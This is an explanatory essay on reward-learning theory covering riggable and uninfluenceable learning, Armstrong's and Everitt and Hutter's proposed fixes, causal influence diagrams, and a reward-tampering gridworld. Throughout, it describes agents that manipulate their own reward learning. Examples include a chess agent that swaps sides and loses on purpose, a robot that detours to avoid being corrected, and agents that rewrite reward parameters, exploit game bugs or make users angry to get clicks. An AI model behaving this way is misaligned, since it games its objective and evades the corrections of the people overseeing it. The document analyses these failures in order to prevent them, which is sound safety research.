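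The two versions differ when Ben learns something new. Suppose that before asking anyone, he finds his mother's diary and learns that she wants him to be a doctor. Only μ_DB and μ_DD remain, and they are equally likely. Asking his mother would make R_D certain, which is worth 1. Asking his father would still give him an even chance of R_B or R_D, which is worth 5.5 on average. Ben now has a reason to avoid asking his mother, and the process has become riggable.

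Weaker evidence has the same kind of effect. If the diary makes her only twice as likely to favour medicine as banking, the chance that she says "banker" falls to ⅓. Asking her is then worth 4, and asking his father is still worth 5.5.

If Ben found the ghost's diary instead, he would change his expectations of both parents by the same amount, because the ghost is the common cause of both answers. In the original version, the two parents had equal chances of saying "banker" only because two probabilities happened to match. If a neighbour tells Ben that his parents disagree, μ_BD and μ_DB remain equally likely and he still can't push the average either way. But he can push it if he learns anything that makes one kind of disagreement more likely than the other.

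Strictly, if Ben could have found the diary from the start, the process was never unriggable, because the definition covers every history, including one where he reads the diary. To show that a process is unriggable but influenceable, a designer must therefore account for everything the agent might find out before it asks. An agent that learns a lot about the people around it will usually find something that favours one source over another. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

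### The twin of the chess player

The theorem shows that unriggable learning always has an uninfluenceable equivalent, or twin, but this does not by itself make unriggable learning safe. Although Armstrong and colleagues work out twins only for versions of the parents example, their method also gives one for the chess player, and the following calculation shows how that twin behaves.

The relevant facts are how the coin would land if the agent does nothing and how it would land if the agent swaps. This gives four environments of probability ¼ each. (The moves of the game carry no further information about the reward function, so we can leave them out.) The starting average is ½R_W + ½(1 − R_W), which is just the constant ½. If the agent does nothing, heads adds R_W − ½ and tails adds ½ − R_W. If it swaps, these are reversed. Adding the changes for both choices gives:

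| Environment | Coin if the agent does nothing | Coin if the agent swaps | Reward function in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | heads | heads | ½ |
| HT | heads | tails | 2R_W − ½ |
| TH | tails | heads | 3/2 − 2R_W |
| TT | tails | tails | ½ |

To check this, we average the reward functions over the two environments that each history leaves open:

- Do nothing, heads (HH or HT): ½ × ½ + ½ × (2R_W − ½) = R_W
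- Do nothing, tails (TH or TT): ½ × (3/2 − 2R_W) + ½ × ½ = 1 − R_W
- Swap, heads (HH or TH): ½ × ½ + ½ × (3/2 − 2R_W) = 1 − R_W
- Swap, tails (HT or TT): ½ × (2R_W − ½) + ½ × ½ = R_W

These are the same averages as in the original example, so the twin is correct. It is uninfluenceable because each environment has a reward function that the agent cannot change. Yet the best policy is still to swap and then lose on purpose, because a policy's value depends on the learning process only through the average reward function after each complete history, and those averages are the same for both processes.

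In the twin, though, the swap works by putting the agent on the side that should lose. It no longer changes the reward function. In HH and TT the reward is ½ whatever happens, so only HT and TH matter. In HT the reward function favours a win for white. If the agent does nothing, the coin lands heads and it has to win the game as white. If it swaps, the coin lands tails and it can let white win by playing badly as black. In TH the agent wants white not to win, and swapping makes it the white player, so it can again play badly.

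The designer wanted an agent that tries to win at chess. Calling its learning uninfluenceable doesn't make it try to win, because the twin's reward functions were chosen to reproduce the old behaviour. The twin also depends on HT and TH, in which the agent's choice changes how the coin lands. If the coin's result doesn't depend on that choice, only HH and TT are possible, and no η on those two gives the right averages. The theorem shows that the label "uninfluenceable" means little unless the designer believes in the environments and reward functions behind it.

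### Average and individual effects

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested comparing the two properties to individual and average treatment effects. If a drug helps half the patients who take it and harms the other half equally, its average treatment effect is zero even though it affects every patient. Carey guessed that uninfluenceable learning is like requiring the agent's decision to have no individual effect on the reward function, and that the paper's other property is like requiring it to have no average effect.

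In the career example, we can treat each environment as a patient, and asking the mother rather than the father as the treatment:

| Environment | Effect on the probability of R_B | Probability for Ann | Probability for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| μ_BD | +1 | 0 | ¼ |
| μ_DB | −1 | 0 | ¼ |
| μ_DD | 0 | ½ | ¼ |

The effect is zero in every environment Ann considers possible, but for Ben it is zero only on average, because the effects in μ_BD and μ_DB cancel. In general, the average effect is P(μ_BD) − P(μ_DB), which gives the same condition for unriggable learning as before. A diary is like a test that identifies which patients the drug will help, and once you have the result, the average effect over all patients no longer matters.

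The comparison also helps explain why uninfluenceable learning is the harder property to establish. A trial can estimate a drug's average effect, but nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it, so any estimate of its effect on that patient depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, Ann and Ben differ only in what they think the other parent would have said.

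For the analogy to hold, the agent's choice must have zero individual effect on which reward function is right, but it can affect how much the agent learns about that reward function. If Ben counts only his mother's opinion, the process is uninfluenceable, even though his choice of which parent to ask still affects what he ends up believing in μ_BD.

### Cancelling the push by arithmetic

If a process is riggable, Armstrong and colleagues can make it unriggable with algebra. They choose a default policy and calculate the average reward function it would lead to. Whenever an action would shift the expected average, they add a correction to every reward function that the agent might end up with after that action:

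T(h_m a) = e′(h_m) − Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e(h_m a o)

Here e′ is the average with all corrections so far, and e is the original average, assuming the agent follows the default policy from then on.

Suppose the child knows that the environment is μ_BD, and the default is to ask the mother. The starting average is R_B. Asking the father would shift it to R_D, so the correction is R_B − R_D, and adding this to R_D gives R_B. The child now has the banker reward function whichever parent it asks.

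The results can be stranger when the observations are uncertain. Suppose the child can either choose banking outright, which is the default, or let a fair coin decide between the two careers. Tossing the coin would change the expected average from R_B to ½R_B + ½R_D, so the correction is ½R_B − ½R_D. The child then ends up with (3/2)R_B − ½R_D if the coin selects banking, and ½R_B + ½R_D if it selects medicine. These average to R_B, as they should, but the first has a negative weight on R_D, which an ordinary mixture of the original reward functions would not have. It therefore rewards the child for doing badly as a doctor. If R_D measured how well patients recover, for example, the child would gain by making them worse.

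The correction also guarantees only that the result is unriggable. The chess process is already unriggable, so every correction is zero and the agent still swaps.

Armstrong had used a related kind of compensation in 2015, but with constants in place of reward functions. When an agent switches from a utility function u to another one, v, it receives a constant that makes up the difference:

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

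If the agent expects 5 from continuing with u and 20 from switching to v, the constants subtract 15, and it expects 5 either way. (To define the last term, the signal to switch passes through a device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.) Armstrong proved that such an agent pursues u before the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the switch. This would remove the motive for the chess swap too, since the constants would cancel any extra reward the agent expected from an easier goal. The drawback is that the agent doesn't care about its future goals until it has them, so it will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under u now.

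### Rejecting policies that shift beliefs

Another approach is to leave the reward functions unchanged and restrict the agent's actions. Everitt and Hutter proposed this in 2016 for an agent that takes one action, receives one reward signal, and infers its true utility function from that signal. Such an agent might tamper with its sensor so that the signal is always high. To prevent this, the agent compares two predictions for each state: the signal it expects, and the signal it would expect if its current beliefs about the utility function were right and the sensor worked. It may take an action only if the two predictions match in every state the action might lead to.

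An action that leaves the sensor stuck on the maximum reward fails this test, because the agent can be sure of seeing the maximum while still doubting that the state is worth that much. Everitt and Hutter proved that if an action passes the test, the agent's expected belief in each utility function after the action equals its current belief. The agent then judges actions by its current beliefs about what is valuable, so it has nothing to gain from tampering.

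They tried this in a toy model with twenty states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck on the lowest reward and stuck on the highest. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck on the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could enter only states where the sensor worked. The test usually excluded even the reversed sensor, because the agent's prior over utility functions was lopsided. If high and low rewards had been equally likely in a state, reversing them would not have changed the predictions, just as the chess swap does not change the average.

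In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter extend the idea to agents that act over many steps and have a separate component for learning the reward function. The agent predicts what data each policy would send to this component and what probability the component would then assign to each reward function. The test permits a policy only if, for every possible reward function, the expected future probability equals the present one. The AI that runs a city could not adopt a plan to fill in the residents' web form itself, because it would expect this to raise the probability of a reward function that rewards everything it does.

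The test can also reject learning that involves no manipulation. If the agent knows that the residents want more money for schools, but the learning component hasn't learned this yet, then letting them fill in the form would change the component's beliefs in a predictable direction. Everitt and Hutter note that when the agent can predict perfectly what the component will learn, there may be no policy that passes. They suggest instead comparing the expected belief with what it would be under a default policy, which would at least allow for changes that were going to happen anyway.

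The chess swap passes the test, since the agent expects to give R_W probability ½ after the toss whatever it does. But Everitt and Hutter's proof that the test removes the direct incentive to corrupt data uses a stricter condition. The expected belief must match the present one for every possible sequence of the agent's actions and ordinary observations, not just on average over those sequences. Suppose the agent's side is an ordinary observation, and the reward function it receives is data for the learning component. If the agent swaps and finds itself playing white, the probability of R_W drops from ½ to 0, so swapping violates the stricter condition. Doing nothing violates it too, because the probability rises from ½ to 1 if the agent then finds itself playing white.

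## What does an agent do when it can influence its reward function?

Everitt and Hutter's tests restrict which policies an agent may choose. Without such a restriction, the agent will influence what it learns whenever this raises its expected reward, even if the result is worse according to every reward function it is considering.

### What the agent gets credit for

V(π), the value that Armstrong and colleagues assign to a policy, multiplies the probability of each complete history by its score, averaged over the reward functions that ρ would then favour. That average score doesn't depend on the policy, so we can calculate it once for each complete history:

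R^ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) × R(h_n)

R^ρ is a reward function, and an agent that maximises V is an ordinary agent that maximises R^ρ. In the career example, R^ρ returns 10 after MB and FB, and 1 after MD and FD. The child therefore acts exactly like a child who has no doubts about its goal and wants to hear the word "banker". *Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post about Dewey's agent, makes the more general point that if the history determines how your utility function changes, the result is also a utility function of the history.

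The post suggests testing such designs by imagining that the agent has a magic button that can rewrite human brains, and asking whether pressing it would have positive expected utility. Ben expects 5.5 from asking either parent. A button that made both parents say "banker" would raise this to 10, so he would give up up to 4.5 to press it.

You can't tell from R^ρ alone whether the learning process is riggable. A designer might want an agent that tries to hear "banker", and that agent would behave just as the child does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask whether the learning process is flawed rather than the behaviour.

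### Paying for an easier reward function

Suppose again that the child knows the environment is μ_BD, so the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues change only the reward for asking the mother, which is now 1 lower under both reward functions.

| Choice | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Under either reward function, the child scores 1 more by asking the father than by asking the mother. But its choice also determines which reward function applies. It scores 9 under R_B if it asks the mother and 1 under R_D if it asks the father, so it asks the mother.

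We can split the difference of 8 into two parts. If both cases were scored under R_D, asking the mother would lower the score from 1 to 0. Replacing R_D with R_B then raises it from 0 to 9. The child loses 1 by doing worse and gains 9 by changing how it is scored, and V adds the two together. The child would still ask the mother if doing worse lowered its score by any amount less than 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy π, from a history h_m, if

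R(h_n) > R(h′_n)

for every complete history h_n that π might lead to, every complete history h′_n that π′ might lead to, and every reward function R to which ρ gives a nonzero probability after some complete history. In other words, the worst result of π beats the best result of π′, whichever reward function turns out to be right.

The definition compares worst and best results because comparing averages would rule out sensible behaviour. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post that uses "unbiased" for roughly what the paper calls unriggable, describes an agent that can either do nothing or find out which of two reward functions is right and pursue it. Suppose the two are equally likely, doing nothing scores 0 under both, and pursuing one scores 1 under that function and −2 under the other. Under either function, the policy of finding out and pursuing the right one scores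 an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, which is worse than doing nothing. But the agent should clearly follow this policy, because it always scores 1 under the function that turns out to be right.

A reader of the post gave a more concrete example of the problem. An agent's designers have made sure that asking a person whether to do something always scores higher than just doing it. The agent is deciding whether to give someone heroin. If it gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 in both cases, but the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving heroin with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives the heroin without asking.

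The reader suggested that the agent should choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. This would work here, since asking is the best action under any mixture of the two functions. Armstrong replied that the current estimate also depends on what the agent has already done. An agent that plans with its current estimate also may have no incentive to learn.

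### Would a different value formula help?

An article on the explainer site Arbital describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident its user wants a package delivered to their home and 40% confident they want it at the office. The robot scores 1 for delivering to the right place and 0 for the wrong one. One route to the user's home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will correct the robot if they see it going the wrong way.

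Suppose the robot plans by the reward function it currently thinks most likely, which favours the house. Passing the restaurant is then worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office. Avoiding the restaurant is worth 1, minus a penalty for the detour, so the robot may take the detour to avoid being corrected. Under V, the robot scores each delivery by what it will believe at the end. Delivering to the house without any feedback is worth 0.6 and passing the restaurant is worth 1, so the robot would give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user. The robot therefore has a reason to learn, but the same scoring rule also leads the child to give up reward to get the mother's answer.

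*Reward function learning the value function*, the companion to Armstrong's post on the learning process, applies three other formulas to a robot that cooks and washes. The robot starts in the centre of a small grid. One square north are two pizzas, worth ½ each under the cooking reward function. One square south is a splash of mud, worth ½ under the washing reward function. A lever one square west makes washing the right task, and a lever two squares east makes cooking the right task. Both tasks are equally likely to be right until the robot reaches a lever. After that, the last lever it reached determines the right task. Each turn gives a reward of −1/20 under both functions, except the last, when the robot walks into a wall and switches itself off.

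Under V, the best policy is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever and stop, which scores 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. This policy already sacrifices reward, because cooking the pizzas and stopping at once would score higher under both reward functions, with 0.95 instead of 0.8 under the cooking function and −0.05 instead of −0.2 under the washing function. But the robot would then still be unsure of its task, so the pizzas count at half value under V and the policy scores only 0.45.

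Counting only future rewards can prevent the trip to the cooking lever, but the robot's total over the whole episode is then below 0.8 in every case. The robot starts out with the same plan, but once it has cooked the pizzas, they no longer matter to it, so it abandons the trip and washes the mud instead. Its total is 0.6 or 0.25, depending on which of two equally attractive plans it adopts at that point. A robot that foresaw this change of mind could work against its future self by washing the mud first, to remove the later temptation, and then pulling the lever and cooking, for a total of 0.65.

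In the second alternative, the agent scores the future by its current beliefs, as the delivery robot did. Armstrong illustrates this by moving each lever into the room with the matching task. At the start, the robot plans to cook and then wash, which it values at 0.6. While cooking, it touches the cooking lever, so it stops caring about the mud and switches itself off. By its original beliefs, that outcome is worth only 0.45.

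The third formula scores each reward by what the robot believes at the time it collects that reward. It is consistent over time, but its best policy is absurd. The robot walks to the cooking lever, cooks, walks to the washing lever, and washes. It gets full credit for both tasks and ends with 1.05.

Armstrong concludes that V is the correct formula. If so, the problem has to be fixed in the learning process. The choice is harder when the user's preferences can change, because there may then be no single right reward function to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of alignment for that setting and finds that each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

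### Why unriggable learning prevents the sacrifice

Suppose that no policy can change the expected probability of any reward function. Let q(R) be this fixed probability for each R. Suppose also that π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to π. For each R, let w(R) be the worst score that π might get and b(R) the best score that π′ might get, so that w(R) > b(R). Then

V(π) ≥ Σ_R q(R) × w(R) > Σ_R q(R) × b(R) ≥ V(π′)

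So π has a higher value than π′, and an agent that maximises V won't choose π′. The argument holds only if q(R) is the same on both sides. q(R) differs when the child pays to ask its mother, because q(R_B) is 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father.

Every uninfluenceable process keeps these probabilities fixed. Every unriggable process with only two reward functions does too, because two different mixtures of R_B and R_D can't have the same average. This result applies to Ben and to the chess player from the previous section. The chess player defeats the designer's intention by swapping the reward functions and losing on purpose, but this isn't a sacrifice with certainty, because no other policy is sure to do better under both R_W and 1 − R_W.

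Armstrong and colleagues state the result for all unriggable processes, but their definition fixes only the average reward function. With more than two reward functions, the average can stay the same while the individual probabilities change, and the result can then fail. Suppose an agent chooses action a or b, and a fair coin then lands heads or tails. There are four reward functions:

| Reward function | a, heads | a, tails | b, heads | b, tails |
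|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| R₂ | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| R₃ | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| R₄ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After a, the agent learns R₃ if the coin lands heads and R₄ if it lands tails. After b, it learns R₁ on heads and R₂ on tails. R₃ and R₄ have the same average as R₁ and R₂, which is 3 after a and 0 after b, so the process is unriggable. Under each of the four functions, every result of a is better than every result of b. But under the function it learns, the agent gets 1 from a and 2 from b however the coin lands, so it chooses b and sacrifices reward with certainty.

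The published proof picks a threshold for each reward function, between the worst score of one policy and the best score of the other, and extends these thresholds to mixtures of reward functions. That extension is impossible in this example because R₁ and R₂ have the same average as R₃ and R₄, so the two pairs would need the same average threshold. But the thresholds for R₁ and R₂ must each lie between 2 and 3, and those for R₃ and R₄ between 0 and 1. A designer who wants the guarantee should therefore check that the expected probability of each reward function is fixed, which is how *Why we want unbiased learning processes* originally defined the property.

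### Every riggable process is one relabelling away

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a result about riggable processes. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the learning process alone, so whatever history used to lead to R now leads to its replacement. It must also respect mixtures: an even mixture of two functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements. The theorem is that for every riggable process, there is some relabelling under which the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. (They state it as "if and only if", but the converse relies on the result about unriggable processes and needs the same stronger condition.)

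The career example shows how the proof works. The child knows that the environment is μ_BD, and there is no charge for asking the mother. We replace R_B and R_D with functions that depend only on whom the child asks:

| Choice | Replacement for R_B | Replacement for R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But the child asks the mother, because asking her still leads to the first column, where the child gets 1, while asking the father still leads to the second, where the child gets 0.

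For a longer episode, Armstrong and colleagues find the latest point at which the agent can still shift its expected average reward function. Two actions at that point must lead to different averages, and nothing the agent does afterwards can shift them further. The relabelling then makes every reward depend only on which of the two actions the agent takes, in the same pattern as the table. Any history that includes neither action scores 0.

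The theorem means that a designer can't show that a riggable process is safe from this failure by examining the process alone. Its safety depends on the particular reward functions involved, so the designer has to examine those too. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the designer's own reward functions will cause a sacrifice, or that many others would. The replacements in the proof are artificial, since no one would want a robot whose whole reward depended on one choice at one moment. In the original career example, both parents are equally easy to ask, so the child manipulates its learning without sacrificing anything.

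Still, any penalty below 9 for asking the mother would turn that example into a sacrifice. Influencing people usually takes time or effort, and a designer will often penalize both under all of the agent's reward functions, as the cooking robot's designer did. The agent will accept the penalty if it gains more from having the easier reward function. When the results of its actions are uncertain, the best and worst cases may overlap, so that the loss is no longer certain in the sense of the definition, but the agent has the same motive.

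### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested these predictions in a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. The middle row contains, from left to right, the father, the agent's starting square, an empty square and the mother. The money is directly above the starting square and a stethoscope directly below. R_B gives 10 for reaching the money, R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

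The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. It can also go straight to the money or the stethoscope without asking, in which case R_B and R_D remain equally likely. With twelve squares and three possible beliefs (certain of R_B, certain of R_D, or evenly split), there are 36 combinations of position and belief.

The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to from each state and corrects the estimate after every step. They took a random action a tenth of the time to explore, and each episode lasted at most ten steps. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup and averaged the results.

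The method suits this world because the agent's beliefs have always settled before it reaches the money or the stethoscope. It would mislead the cooking robot, which cooks the pizzas before it reaches the lever, because Q-learning would credit the pizzas at half value when the robot cooks them.

For each of four priors, Armstrong and colleagues compared two agents. The standard agent accepts the first answer it gets from either parent. The second agent's reward function is the one it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whatever it actually does. They also used the mother's answer to define the "true" reward for both agents. In the table, the nominal reward is the reward the standard agent itself expects.

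| Prior | What the standard agent does | Nominal reward | True reward | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of μ_BD | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Certain of μ_DD | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| μ_BB and μ_DD equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

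In μ_BD, the comparison agent goes straight up to the money. The standard agent walks two squares to the mother, hears an answer that was already certain, walks back and takes the money. If it skipped the visit, it would stay evenly split between the two reward functions and count the money at half value, for a total of 4.9. The visit adds four turns, which lowers the reward under either reward function, so this is a sacrifice with certainty.

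In 2015, Armstrong predicted that agents would ask pointless questions. In the cake-or-death puzzle, if cake is the easy option, an agent that already knows the programmer will say "cake" will still accept a loss to have the answer confirmed.

In μ_DD, both parents would say "doctor", and the standard agent avoids them because asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn it 0.7, whereas taking the money while still evenly split earns a nominal 4.9. Armstrong and colleagues write that the agent "knows" what it would hear, and the quotation marks are justified because a Q-learner needs no concept of a parent or an answer to behave this way. Over many episodes, it learns that entering certain squares leads to low rewards, and it stops entering them.

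With all four environments equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable, and the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The round trip and the final step take three turns, which cost 0.3. By the mother's standard, it then gets:

- 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 if both parents say "banker"
- −0.3 if the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor", because it fetches the stethoscope when it should have taken the money
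- −0.3 if the mother says "doctor" and the father "banker", because it makes the opposite mistake
- 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if both say "doctor"

The average is 9.8 / 4 = 2.45. An agent that took the money without asking anyone would average ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, twice as much, because it would be right half the time and take only one turn. The father's answer gives no information about the mother's, so obeying him only means giving up the money half the time.

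This result depends heavily on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer defined the true reward instead, the standard agent would get its full 5.2, and the comparison agent, which walks further to ask the wrong parent, would get (9.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 2.25. The experiment therefore shows that the standard agent chooses between parents by distance, not that it asks the wrong one. It also shows that a designer who cares which parent the agent asks must build that preference into the learning process. The results for the first two priors are more robust, because the detour to the mother is a waste under both reward functions, and an agent that takes the money when both parents would say "doctor" is wrong by either parent's standard.

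All of these policies are simple enough to work out by hand, so the training mainly shows that a standard algorithm finds them without prompting. Armstrong and colleagues also made the agent's task easier. They assume that it knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, and in the simulation its beliefs are part of its state and change by a fixed rule as soon as it enters a parent's square. Without these simplifications, the agent would have to discover for itself that people's answers affect its score, and these experiments don't test whether trained language models do this.

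When the parents always agree, the learning is uninfluenceable, and both agents learn to ask the father and do as he says. The agents' learning curves were so similar that Armstrong and colleagues left out the graph.

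## Where does the motive to change a reward function come from?

An agent has a motive to influence its reward function only if it can, and only if doing so would raise the reward it is maximising. A designer can therefore remove the motive by making the reward function impossible to influence, as uninfluenceable learning does, or by ensuring that the agent would gain nothing from influencing it even though it can. To see when an agent would gain, we need a causal graph that shows both what the agent is maximising and what it can affect.

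### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent all other variables. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

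*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node with arrows into fitness and into the step count on a fitness tracker. The only information link runs from the step count to the recommendation, because the program cannot observe physical activity directly. The designer specifies the probabilities for every node except the decision. The agent chooses the rule for making the decision, which is called its policy.

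The 2019 paper also gives a test for which variables an agent would benefit from influencing. A variable passes if a directed path still leads from it to a utility node after deleting the information links that carry nothing useful. Physical activity passes because it affects fitness. But in the diagram, the program can't change how active the person is, so the test can identify variables that the agent can't influence.

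### The test for an instrumental goal

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing requirement. Its main example is an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user in order to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the algorithm to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to change the user's opinions to make clicks more likely.

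Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose that political posts make the user angry and other posts leave the user calm, and that the probability of a click is as follows:

| Post | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Other | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best policy is to show political posts, which lead to a click with probability 0.6. To find out whether the algorithm benefits from changing the user's mood, we calculate how likely a click would be if the algorithm showed the same political post but the user's mood were what it would have been after another post. This counterfactual probability is 0.3. The other 0.3 comes from making the user angry, and without it the algorithm would do better to show something else.

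The formal definition generalises this comparison. Let U be the total utility, and let U(X_d) be the utility if the variable X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects as usual. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π* and given what the agent has observed,

E[U(X_d) | π*] ≠ E[U | π*]

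A diagram has arrows but no probabilities, so it can only show whether such an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* proves that, in a diagram with one decision, the incentive is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

One half of the proof shows that there is no incentive without a path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision, so replacing X by X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, the utility is the same whatever value X has. For the other half, the paper constructs probabilities that create the incentive in any diagram that has such a path. No test that uses the arrows alone can therefore be more accurate.

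An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another; the probabilities determine whether it does. If anger had no effect on clicks, so that both columns of the table were the same, the diagram could still contain the arrow from opinions to clicks, but the algorithm would gain nothing by making the user angry. We can therefore rule out an instrumental goal when the diagram lacks the necessary path, but we can't conclude that the goal exists just because the path does.

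A missing path rules out only changes that the agent makes in order to get reward. The agent may still change something as a side effect. The test also depends on the diagram having the right arrows. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* compares pairs of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, and the test gives the correct answer only for the diagram whose arrows follow the full causal structure. Two diagrams can therefore agree on every prediction but differ on what the agent has reason to influence, as in the case of Ann and Ben, who expected the same answers from their parents.

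If every path from X to utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to get better information from it. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens because it will steer better when it can see.

*Agent Incentives* suggests a redesign of the algorithm that chooses posts. Its designers could reward it for predicted clicks, using a separate model of what the original user would have clicked on. In the example above, the original user is calm, so a political post now earns 0.3 and another post earns 0.4, and the algorithm shows the other post. Political posts would still make the user angry. The algorithm has just as much influence as before, but the path from the user's mood to its reward has gone. (The prediction really has to be about the original user. A model trained on the clicks of users whom earlier posts had already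 made angry would bring the incentive back.)

### A reward function that changes over time

In Armstrong and colleagues' history graph, the reward function R lies on a path from the policy to the final reward r, so the test doesn't rule out an instrumental goal to influence R. The environment graph removes the part of that path that leads into R. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) also consider how to remove the part that leads out of R.

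It may seem impossible to cut the path from the reward function to the reward, since the reward has to come from some reward function. Their model makes it possible by having a separate reward function for every time step. At time t the world is in a state S_t, the agent takes an action A_t, and the agent's reward comes from the implemented reward function R_t:

r_t = R_t(S_t)

The intended reward function, R_*, is what the user really wants, and it stays fixed. The implemented one changes according to the probabilities

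P(R_{t+1} | R_t, R_*, S_t, A_t)

R_* appears here because the user corrects the implemented function to bring it closer to the intended one. A_t appears because the agent's actions can affect the corrections or change the implemented function directly.

Some of this influence is harmless. If an agent walks up to its user and the user corrects it, the agent has affected its reward function in a way the user would welcome. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore define tampering by the conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to end up matching the intended one, for example that nobody rewrites its code or skews the feedback. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. Some versions of Super Mario, for instance, have a bug that allows a player to run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent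 could use it to set its own score. (The paper treats separately the related problem of an agent that feeds false inputs to a sound reward function, such as a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.)

A standard agent maximises the expected sum of the rewards r_t. Its first action can affect the next reward in two ways:

- A₁ → S₂ → r₂, by changing the world
- A₁ → R₂ → r₂, by changing how the world is scored

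The second path continues through R₂ → R₃ → r₃ and so on, so one change can increase reward for the rest of the episode. Because R₂ lies on a path from a decision to a utility node, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with it. The path alone doesn't prove that the agent has this goal. For example, if the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent could gain nothing by changing it.

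### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the reward is

r_t = d_t × (diamonds in the goal area) + k_t × (rocks in the goal area)

The implemented reward function has two parameters, d_t and k_t, each of which is always either 1 or −1. Their intended values are d = 1 and k = −1, but both start with the opposite sign, so the function rewards rocks. Each parameter has a square on the grid that flips its sign when the agent stands on it. Another square contains the user, and when the agent visits it, both parameters are set to their intended values. The user assumes that the agent will not avoid the user's square or visit the parameter squares.

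| Implemented reward function | d | k | One diamond in the goal area | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After tampering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best policy for a standard agent is to set both parameters to 1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. Visiting the user would make diamonds valuable, but rocks would lose their value.

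Stepping on the parameter squares counts as tampering only because the designer regards those squares as the reward function and has assumptions about how it should change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that nobody could identify tampering in an ordinary description of the environment, because the parameter squares would be like any others and stepping on them would just be good play. Anyone who applies the model to a real system has to decide which parts of the machine, and which people, belong to the reward function.

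### Judging the future by the present reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Schmidhuber's solution was for the agent to evaluate every future state with the reward function it has now. At time k, such a current-reward agent replaces the standard objective

R_{k+1}(S_{k+1}) + R_{k+2}(S_{k+2}) + …

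with

R_k(S_{k+1}) + R_k(S_{k+2}) + …

The agent can no longer change R_k, the reward function that does the scoring, because R_k was in place before the agent chose A_k. Its later reward functions have no arrows into the scores it is maximising now.

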